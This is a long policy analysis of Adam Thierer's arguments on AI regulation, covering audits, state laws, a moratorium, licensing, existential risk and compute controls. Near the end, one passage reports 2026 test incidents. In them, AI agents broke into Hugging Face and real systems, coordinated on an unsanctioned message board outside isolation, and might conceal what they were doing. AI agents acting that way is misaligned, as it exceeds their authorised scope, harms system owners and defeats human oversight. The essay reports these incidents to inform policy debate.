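Policy Study 283 proposes an alternative with two layers, the first of which is professional. Thierer wants companies to appoint chief ethical officers trained and certified by an outside body. He also wants seals of approval for AI products, similar to the Kitemark that Britain's standards body has issued since 1903. Companies would audit themselves or hire specialists to do it, using a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He concedes that there may already be too many competing ethics efforts and that some should merge.

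His model is the International Association of Privacy Professionals, founded in 2000, which trains and certifies privacy officers. He points out that it flourished without an overarching federal privacy law. But the same study lists federal laws on medical, financial and children's data that were already in force by then, so companies had legal reasons to hire the people the association certified.

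The second layer is existing law. Civil rights statutes already prohibit discrimination in employment, housing and credit, whether or not a computer is involved. Thierer also counts on the deception cases, lawsuits and recalls that back up soft law. In February 2023, a federal recall led to a software update for more than 300,000 Teslas with the "full self-driving" package. Thierer accepts that some advance rules may eventually be necessary, and that government uses such as predictive policing need closer oversight because governments can coerce people.

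Existing law applies to hiring software. In 2024 a federal judge let a rejected applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a company whose software screens candidates for employers. But most rejected applicants don't know that software scored them, and they can't see how it scored anyone else. A compulsory audit would produce the evidence that a civil rights claim needs. The protection existing law offers also depends on who enforces it. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that are neutral on paper but disadvantage a protected group. Complaints about algorithms are usually of this kind.

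### The case for mandates

Chilson and Thierer mainly criticize "unlawfulness by default", a phrase from Malgieri and Pasquale's *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). Under that proposal, developers would first assess their own systems. A high-risk system would be presumed illegal until its developer satisfied a regulator that it was accurate, fair and non-discriminatory. This is almost exactly the precautionary principle as Thierer defines it, though applied only to high-risk systems. The proposal has the advantage of placing the burden of proof on the developer, who has the data, but requiring proof of fairness is open to Thierer's measurement objection.

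There is good evidence that companies' own checks miss serious bias. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that chose patients for extra care. The software used a patient's predicted cost to estimate how sick the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Neither the maker nor the hospitals had caught the bias. But once the researchers told the maker, it worked with them on a fix, though no audit law required it to.

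Voluntary audits can also mislead. Policy Study 283 recommends O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing as an example of the growing private market for audits. In 2021 the interview software company HireVue publicised an audit by that firm as good news about the fairness of its assessments, but the audit had covered only one type. *Outsider Oversight*, a study of auditing in other fields, warns that conflicts of interest can compromise third-party audits and that nondisclosure agreements can hide findings.

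Some of Thierer's critics on the left are nearly as sceptical of audits as he is. The AI Now Institute thinks audits risk entrenching the tech industry's power and distracting from structural remedies. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled understanding of what an algorithmic audit is. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from Thierer about the lesson of financial auditing, and want the government to require AI audits by professional auditors. Their proposal deals with the missing standards, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest if companies still chose and paid their auditors, as employers do in New York.

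### What New York's law achieved

Wright and colleagues tested compliance with Local Law 144 in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with no audit might be breaking the law, be exempt or not use such software at all, and an outsider can't tell which. The study calls this "null compliance".

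Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

New York's experience weakens the case for mandates, but not in the way Thierer predicted. He feared that paperwork would paralyse companies, whereas most of these employers published nothing. When companies can decide whether a mandate covers them, it has much the same weakness as a voluntary code.

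### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's much more ambitious AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems that make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to document known risks. Those businesses had to run a risk management programme, complete impact assessments at least once a year, tell people when a system was involved, and let them correct data and appeal against a bad decision. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so it did not allow the private lawsuits that made NEPA so slow.

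Three days after the signing, Thierer published *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. He feared that every state would write its own version. Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* objects that such laws would require assessments from an enormous range of ordinary businesses that merely use AI. When Polis signed the act, he wrote that it departed from usual practice by regulating discriminatory results regardless of intent, and he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

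They struggled to agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed the start from February to June 2026. They have since removed the duty of care, the ban on algorithmic discrimination and the impact assessments, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, which says that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to gut the law. In late October 2026 Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* still treated Colorado as the test case for state regulation and described a court fight over it. But with its central duties gone, the act can't show whether they would have reduced discrimination or cost as much as Thierer feared.

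Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025. Thierer testified against it and co-signed a letter to Governor Glenn Youngkin, who vetoed the bill in March. In *Lawfare Daily*, Frazier, Thierer and Patja (2025) list the veto among the major developments of that spring.

### The learning period moratorium

Nine days after his Colorado essay, Thierer proposed that Congress stop the patchwork altogether by declaring a learning period moratorium, a fixed time in which governments could not add AI-specific regulation but existing law would still apply. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* traces the idea to him and quotes his view that the moratorium should block any new general-purpose AI regulator. Thierer (2024) took the proposal to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that June. Testifying again in May 2025, he asked whether AI would be "born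 free", as he thinks the internet was, or born in a regulatory cage.

By then the House had a version of the moratorium in its budget bill. The clause, reproduced in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have preempted, or overridden, state law and put almost nothing in its place. The House passed the bill. Senators tried tying the moratorium to broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

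Opponents of the moratorium argue that states legislate because Congress doesn't. More than 140 organisations, including universities and labour unions, signed a letter warning that the moratorium would let companies cause harm without consequences. StateScoop reported that Neil Richards, a law professor, told a House hearing that state AI laws had mainly protected consumers and that preempting them would be "reckless".

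According to a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a moratorium on state AI laws would put pressure on Congress to act, because members could no longer cite state activity as a reason to do nothing. This is possible, but Thierer's own forecasts count against it. In January 2024 he published an essay titled "My 2024 Tech Policy Prediction is Same as Always: No Legislative Action". If he is usually right about that, a moratorium would in practice mean no new AI laws.

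A ten-year ban on state rules, combined with an inactive Congress, would also weaken soft law by removing most of the pressure for formal regulation. Fear of regulation supported both the video game ratings and the cybersecurity practices in Thierer's 2020 case studies. Policy Study 283 relies on the same incentive when it tells developers that certification is in their interest because it relieves some of that pressure.

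Thierer (2025) replies in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that plenty of law would remain and that states could still pass technology-neutral rules. A state could presumably require every employer to test its hiring methods for bias, whether it used software or a paper quiz. New York City could not have enforced Local Law 144 under the moratorium, because that law covers only automated tools. It is hard to say how many other laws would survive, since the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds very little agreement among experts on what counts as a generally applicable law.

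This is a reasonable answer to the charge that companies could do as they liked, but it doesn't address the incentive problem. Thierer also says that more than 1,000 AI-related measures were pending in 2025, but most proposals never become law, so the figure is little guide to the compliance costs companies actually faced. A ten-year freeze is also an odd remedy from someone so worried that law can't keep up with technology, because the freeze would itself be a statute that Congress might be slow to revise.

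### The preemption fight of 2026

After the Senate vote, Thierer kept the moratorium as one option. At the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) that September, he urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework, which he said could instead preempt particular state laws, starting with those on the most advanced models.

The White House moved first, with an executive order in December 2025 that threatened to withhold certain federal funds, including broadband money, from states because of their AI laws. The order also directed two presidential advisers to draft a national standard that would preempt state law, as Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported. On 20 March 2026 the administration sent Congress seven recommendations, the last of which was preemption. The Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026) welcomed it as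 exactly what was needed.

Six days later, Thierer (2026) testified to a House subcommittee at a hearing on the thirtieth anniversary of the Telecommunications Act. He has long credited that act with leaving the internet mostly unregulated, but this time he focused on its failures. He said its vague provisions had let the Federal Communications Commission gain power from a law that was supposed to limit it, and he warned Congress not to let the commission become a "Federal Computer Commission". This history should worry supporters of a national AI framework, since an ambiguous one could give a federal agency more power over AI than any state has.

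Thierer's support for preemption also had limits. In June, press reports suggested that the White House might offer tech companies some preemption if they backed a package of online safety bills. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), Withrow and Thierer called this a bad deal and urged the companies to reject it. The industry was running its own campaign for preemption. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that promotes it. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

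In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI*, Thierer (2026) expects them to prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House, and thinks a comprehensive federal law is unlikely. He predicts more state rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and new ones on robots, and expects them to hurt small developers and open-source AI most. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, is more hopeful, and thinks that although the new Congress wants heavy regulation, the threat of a presidential veto could push it towards a lighter law. Thierer's forecast seems more likely to be right, because a veto threat can block a strict bill but gives Democrats little reason to vote for a light one that overrides state laws.

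## AI licensing, existential risk and proposed bans, from 2023

In May 2023 a debate began over AI licensing, which would require developers to get a government permit before training or releasing certain systems. Thierer's fight over preemption was a separate dispute about which government should regulate AI.

The debate over AI licensing started at a Senate hearing on 16 May, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, and could revoke those licences. The law firm Pillsbury listed supporters of a new agency from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham. IBM also testified, and Axios (2023) reported that the company clearly differed from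 OpenAI on licensing.

Nine days later Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also wanted a new agency. Microsoft proposed licences for the most capable models and for the data centres behind them. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then released a legislative framework, which Reason described as combining licensing, a new agency and more liability for developers. Microsoft praised the framework in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*.

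### Thierer's objections to licensing

In June 2023, Chilson and Thierer replied to the hearing with *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, published by the R Street Institute. They argued that agencies are usually created to concentrate expertise, but that the expertise needed to regulate AI is already spread across dozens of agencies. Someone who can judge a driverless car may know nothing about AI in policing. They argued that an agency with power over every use of AI would therefore become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

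That is a strong argument against a general AI agency, but Altman had proposed licensing only systems above a threshold. Testing whether a new model can help someone break into a power station is specialised work that the road safety agency isn't equipped to do.

Their second objection was regulatory capture. Leading AI companies would help write the first rules and benefit if those rules raised their rivals' costs. In his 2025 House testimony, Thierer quoted the line that "paperwork favors the powerful". Many people who disagree with him about regulation share this worry. The AI Now Institute asks in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) whether a scheme like Microsoft's would favour incumbents, and Axios (2023) reported that smaller companies and researchers feared they couldn't afford to comply.

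Axios also quoted Paul Barrett of New York University, who predicted that once Congress had a specific bill, companies would say it was not quite right. By May 2025 Altman and Smith were urging senators to take a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*. Their quick retreat complicates the idea that licensing was a good way to hobble competitors. Perhaps they only wanted licensing on their own terms. That would justify Thierer's suspicion of their motives, but it is weak evidence about what an actual licensing law would do.

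Chilson and Thierer also expected that an agency would restrict open-source AI. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, change and run it. A regulator can order a company to switch off a chatbot but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so a cautious regulator would probably refuse many open releases. Their objection about delay repeats their 2022 argument against certification.

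In July 2023 Thierer wrote an essay on whether telecom licensing was a good model for AI. One danger is that regulators could put informal pressure on AI licensees, as they do on licensed broadcasters. Another difficulty, according to Brookings, is that open models are freely available, whereas airwaves are scarce, and even with airwaves, cheap equipment lets people transmit without a licence. AI licences therefore couldn't ration a scarce resource as broadcast licences do, but they might still improve safety, which is the purpose of pilot licences.

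TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports that Thierer also thought catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and that he doubted China would follow the same rules. His alternative, which he presented to Congress in 2024, was to make agencies list the rules that already apply to AI and then fill any gaps with targeted remedies, according to the R Street Institute's *Witnesses warn lawmakers against overregulating AI at joint economics hearing*.

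### The case for licensing frontier models

The most careful case for licensing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), came a month after Chilson and Thierer's essay. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues limited their argument to frontier models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models whose capabilities could threaten public safety. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation might fail: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release; developers struggle to stop a released model from being misused; and capabilities spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation.

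"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, proposed safety standards, reporting requirements so that regulators could see what companies were building, and some way to enforce compliance. The standards would include risk assessments before release and scrutiny by outside experts. Licensing was one option for enforcement. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, the paper describes a licence to "widely deploy" a frontier model, and potentially to develop one, and compares it with existing permits in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

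The proposal answers several of Thierer's objections. A rule for a handful of models would exempt almost all AI developers and give an agency a specific subject to master. The proposal also gives a reason his preferred remedies might not be enough. A court can award damages after a model helps someone attack a hospital, and a regulator can recall a car, but neither can take back a model that criminals have already copied.

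The proposal is weaker on testing. A licence makes people safer only if the regulator can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and if capabilities do appear unexpectedly, a test before release could miss them. The agency would also depend on the companies it licensed for much of its information, so the risk of regulatory capture would remain.

### Thierer's test for existential risk

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (R Street Policy Study 291), Thierer (2023) reserves the word "existential" for threats to humanity's continued existence. Social media may do serious damage, but it doesn't meet that definition. He thinks looser usage exaggerates threats and makes people ignore the real ones. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) develops this complaint.

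Thierer had already written in August 2020 that soft law would not be enough for some risks, and that genuine existential threats would still require hard law, even though the pacing problem would make it difficult. This is a large concession from someone who usually presents soft law as the realistic option, and it makes much of his argument depend on whether advanced AI is a genuine existential threat.

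The study repeats Thierer's earlier conditions for precaution (a harm that is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic) but joins them with "or" and adds harms "directly threatening to life and limb". If meeting one condition is enough, ordinary cars would justify precaution. If a harm must meet all of them, as his earlier writing suggested, an extinction risk would hardly ever qualify until it was too late, because it would have to be both probable and immediate.

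Thierer applies neither reading of the test to lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which choose and attack targets without a human operator. He calls their risks tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, and accepts that they may require some precautionary regulation. Here he leaves probability and immediacy out of the test. Human extinction caused by a superintelligent AI would also be irreversible and catastrophic, so tangibility must be why he treats the two differently. An armed drone is easier to picture than a superintelligent AI, but that is a poor guide to which is more dangerous.

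### Bostrom's five controls

Much of the study responds to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If nuclear bombs had been easy to make from household materials, for instance, a few malicious people could have wrecked the world. Inventions can't be undone, so Bostrom considers how people might survive a black ball. Thierer discusses five of Bostrom's proposals.

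| Bostrom's proposal | Thierer's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop dangerous information from spreading | Rejects it, mostly by implication | Limits on dual-use knowledge would also catch useful research |
| Restrict materials and infrastructure | May help with killer robots, but not with computing power | Weapons are trackable, while code is intangible |
| Deter wrongdoers by making it likelier that they get caught | May help with killer robots | He says little more about it |
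| Be more cautious and assess risks better | Has merit | Developers and professional bodies can do much of it voluntarily |
| Set up surveillance and enforcement to stop destructive acts | Rejects it | Unworkable worldwide, and dangerous in itself |

The fifth verdict is the most persuasive. Thierer asks who would fund and run a worldwide surveillance system, and why any government would allow real-time monitoring of its laboratories. Scientists who feared for their trade secrets might also abandon research that reduces other risks. He quotes the remark that global totalitarianism "is its own existential risk". Bostrom admits that surveillance on this scale has enormous dangers. But global surveillance is the most extreme proposal on the list, and rejecting it is not an argument against licensing a few companies with very large data centres.

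### Can governments control computing power?

The second control, restricting "compute" (the computing power used to train and run AI), matters more for licensing, and Thierer argues that governments can't do it meaningfully. Computers are everywhere and have endless uses, unlike uranium, which is rare, hard to handle and has few uses. He cites a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. Governments were also spending heavily to get more computing power, so he expected them to ignore any call to limit it.

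Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave the main reply in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that are detectable because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to supply them and officials can count them. Very few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of those chips. Governments could therefore see who is training large models, direct chips towards safer uses, or enforce a rule by cutting off supply.

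Thierer's own study contains evidence for this. It later describes American export restrictions that limited China's access to high-end AI chips. He predicts that buyers will evade the restrictions and that other sellers will appear, and both have happened to some extent. But a control can make breaking the rules harder even if it doesn't stop everyone.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this reply has limits. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so a dangerous capability that needs a giant data centre this year may need much less later. Badly designed controls could also invade privacy and concentrate power. Compute rules therefore look most useful for slowing the first few developers of a new capability. Thierer is right that they can't contain it for good, but they can be enforced to some degree, which he denies.

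### Treaties and risk substitution

Thierer is just as doubtful about treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and immediately began a massive secret biological weapons program. South Africa and Iraq also ignored the treaty. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty banning landmines. He concludes that no major power will limit its own AI development while its rivals continue theirs.

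The Soviet breach is strong evidence against that treaty, which, as Thierer notes, had no real enforcement mechanism. Nuclear agreements, which had inspections, have a better record. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 by the time he wrote. He accepts that international efforts helped, but says nobody can separate their effect from that of the high cost of building a bomb, which wouldn't restrain software in the same way. If Sastry and colleagues are right about chips, though, the need for expensive hardware also constrains frontier AI.

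His more interesting argument concerns risk substitution, in which a measure against one danger exposes the same people to another. For example, a country that freezes its military AI may become easier to attack. Checking for such substitution is a sensible test of any proposed ban, but the test applies equally to permissionless innovation. If the United States races to stay ahead of China, it reduces the risk of falling behind but may increase the risk that both countries build something they can't control.

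A treaty might also offer countries something in return for accepting limits. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States give China equal access to chips if both countries limit the pace of frontier development, including a ban on AI that improves itself. The United States would be taking a large risk, since China could draw level or even take the lead. Still, Thierer's forecast is about governments asked to give something up, so it applies less well to a trade that each side might prefer to an uncontrolled race.

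Instead of treaties, Thierer wants constant communication between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and small coalitions such as the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States). He also accepts that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could write "or even enforce" voluntary best practices and award seals of approval. The agency is an odd model for a voluntary body, because its inspectors can check nuclear material under binding agreements that countries have signed, and a voluntary AI body would have no such right.

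Thierer returned to the subject in January 2025 in "The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties", a Lawfare essay written with Keegan McBride. His forecast about weapons has held up fairly well so far. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The agreement is some progress, but it is close to what Thierer expected from the major powers. If they signed a binding text, that would be the first real evidence against his forecast.

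### Can people learn from an extinction?

Permissionless innovation depends on trial and error, and Bostrom objects that this method works only if people survive to learn from their mistakes. Engineers learned to build safer bridges by studying those that collapsed, but nobody would be left to study human extinction. Bostrom therefore concluded in a 2002 paper that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error".

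Thierer quotes this and replies that it doesn't make the precautionary principle the right default, since Bostrom himself thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe. That is true, but it doesn't address the objection. Bostrom proposes slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect people, and someone could accept that while leaving nearly every other invention alone.

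The study ends with Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life might end by the close of the century unless a single government controlled all major weapons. No world government appeared, and the catastrophe didn't happen. Thierer takes this as a warning against fatalism. The outcome does show that Russell was overconfident, but it is weak evidence about how large the danger was, because people can survive a serious risk by luck.

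A better defence of trial and error would be that small failures come first and teach people how to prevent large ones. The dispute depends largely on whether this is true of AI, and the events of 2026 offer some evidence. In a July test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

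People survived these failures, investigated them and published what they found, which is how trial and error should work. The Los Angeles Times reported that California also sued OpenAI under existing law in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Ryan Calo had identified foreseeability as the weak point in 2014, so the case may show whether ordinary liability can handle machines that behave in ways their makers did not expect.

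But the incidents happened during testing, before recalls and consumer protection usually apply, and the owners of the systems had not agreed to take part. People can also learn only from failures they notice. A system capable enough to cause a catastrophe might also be better at hiding what it was doing, in which case small failures would no longer be a reliable warning.

### State laws and the federal takedown

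California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States at a law on frontier AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors, but would not have needed a licence. Thierer lists two coalition letters against the bill among his work. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, Thierer published an essay called "California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism".

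The bill let developers write their own safety plans, so "extremism" is a strong word for it. The AI Now Institute describes large parts of the technology industry fighting even this narrow measure. Anthropic eventually said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain.

Later state laws required less. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

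These laws turn some of the voluntary promises that Thierer favours into legal duties. The two reporting deadlines are a small example of the patchwork he warned about. His claim that state rules hurt small developers most doesn't fit New York's law, which applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The federal government went much further, without a new statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to pull two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from use worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that both restrictions had eased. Lawyers doubted that the takedown would survive in court, because the export rules predated AI models that customers use over the internet.

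Thierer and Chilson condemned the takedown, warning that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make companies slow to release new models, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). This was consistent with Policy Study 291, which had accepted export controls only when narrowly targeted. Microsoft's Smith, by contrast, told Fortune (2026) that the government was right to act on an urgent risk but had only one tool it could use.

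Both criticisms are fair, and together they expose a problem for Thierer's long-held view that America needs no AI regulator. In June, the government intervened without one. Officials who believed they faced an emergency used the most readily available power, export controls, and developers had no published standard to meet. A licensing statute could have set that standard and given Anthropic a way to appeal. Thierer could reply that officials who misuse export controls would misuse licences too, as the broadcasting regulators did.

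The executive order of the same month, which set up voluntary federal reviews of advanced models, hasn't solved this. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework for those reviews and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The centre leans left, but its complaint resembles Thierer's 2020 request that the government publish all its guidance. An unpublished voluntary rule is coercive in the way soft law can be, but lacks the openness he asked for.

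### The superintelligence ban

Some proposals in Congress went well beyond licensing. According to Reason, Hawley wanted developers to submit frontier models to the Energy Department before deployment, for potential nationalisation. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. It would also direct the administration to seek international agreements on AI safety.

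Thierer and his colleague Thielman attacked the bill within a week, in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They called its measures some of the most radical in American legislative history. They also accused Sanders of contradicting himself, because he had earlier proposed that the public take a 50 percent stake in the leading AI companies and share in the profits, which would shrink as the government restricted those companies more tightly. This led them to suggest that the real aim might be government control.

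The two positions are in tension, but someone can consistently want the public to own half of an industry and want that industry to stop building its most dangerous product, much as a government can tax tobacco while discouraging smoking. Thierer and Thielman have a stronger argument about cost. They cite a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032, and a pause could put much of that at risk. But supporters of the ban believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and a large investment in building it won't reassure them. To persuade them, Thierer would have to argue that the danger is small or that a ban would make it worse. He attempts the second with his arguments about rival countries and risk substitution.
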